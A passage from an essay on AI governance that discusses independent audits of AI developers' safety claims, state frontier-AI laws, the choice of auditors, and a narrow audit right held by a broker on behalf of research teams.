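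In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed that independent auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, using extensive access to non-public information. They describe four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration up to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Such audits would tell the public much more than a brokered agreement could. But a broker doesn't have to wait for them, because it needs to check only the promises in its own agreement.

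California's frontier AI law takes a related approach. As Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies can verify the claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. These laws concern risks to the public, so they are unlikely to help a researcher who wants to know whether the developer has been reading their draft.

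Finding a suitable auditor may be difficult. The US agencies encourage developers to work with independent outside auditors, but critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, according to Johnson. The critics ask why the companies don't use established security firms. These firms would be well qualified to examine access logs and server settings, but less qualified to judge whether a safeguard was really off. A broker may need both kinds of auditor, and should ask each about its other work for the developer.

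A narrow audit right addresses most of developers' reasonable concern that any auditor might leak a secret, especially if the broker also works with their competitors. The broker would hold this right, rather than each research team, and an independent auditor would use it to answer specific questions, such as whether the model had changed. Researchers could ask the broker for a check when their results looked odd. If the auditor found that the developer had switched versions, the team should get extra access to make up for the lost weeks and be free to publish what happened.
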